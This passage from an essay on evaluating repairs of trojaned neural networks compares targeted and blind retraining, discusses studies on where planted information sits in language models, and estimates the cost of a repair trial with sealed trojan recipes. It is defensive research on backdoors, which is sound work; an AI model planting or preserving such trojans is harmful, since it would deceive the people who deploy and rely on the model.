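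Both versions used examples of the fault, so neither was a blind repair. The comparison tests whether knowing where a fault is helps a repairer who already knows what it is. The targeted version also trained far fewer weights, 3.3 million against 15 million in the model where it did better. Training an equally narrow band of the wrong layers would show whether the location mattered or only the number of weights.

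*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar result from attempts to make language models forget facts. In a controlled experiment, the researchers could identify exactly where the planted information was, but its location did not predict which intervention would work better. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed for checking such diagnoses by fixing in advance which weights will store a fact. Organisers of a repair trial could do the same with some of their trojans, then score the diagnosed location separately from the repair.

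These studies support using a known trigger to repair a planted trojan, but they give much weaker support to limiting the repair to the part of the network where the flaw seems to be.

### The cost, and whether any method could pass

The invented trial has 240 trojaned or clean networks and four treatments, which makes 960 repairs. If each took as long as Yang and colleagues' blind retraining, a machine like theirs would need about 17 days, plus time for retuning and repetitions. Using three networks per procedure instead of ten would cut this to about a week and lose little information about new procedures. Preparing the trojans probably takes more work than running the repairs, since the planters have to design 20 different recipes and check that each one produces working trojans. A public collection of sealed procedures would let many trials share that work, but the organisers would have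 to replace the procedures as repairers learned from their scores.

A small company could still afford the most informative part of the trial, which is rerunning a finished repair with a wrong diagnosis. This needs no new networks and roughly doubles the computation for that treatment. It can show that a diagnosis is unnecessary before anyone pays for the rest of the trial.

The trial does not have to produce a single pass or fail, because a firm can make a limited claim. It can claim that its repair lowers the ASR of patch trojans more than blind retraining does, with a stated loss of accuracy and against attackers who don't know the method. Existing repairs could plausibly meet that standard. No repair could pass on the broadest claims. No number of sampled procedures can show that a repair works against every attacker, and Reese and colleagues regard complete removal without damage as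 unsolved.

A more serious form of the objection is that strict limits might lead buyers to reject useful repairs. If the carmaker can't replace its classifier, cutting the ASR from 86% to 6% is worthwhile even if the trojan can return. The organisers should therefore set each limit to suit the decision that depends on it. A carmaker choosing between two repairs needs only to know which is better, while one deciding whether to put a repaired classifier on the road needs evidence of a much lower failure rate than 20 procedures can establish.
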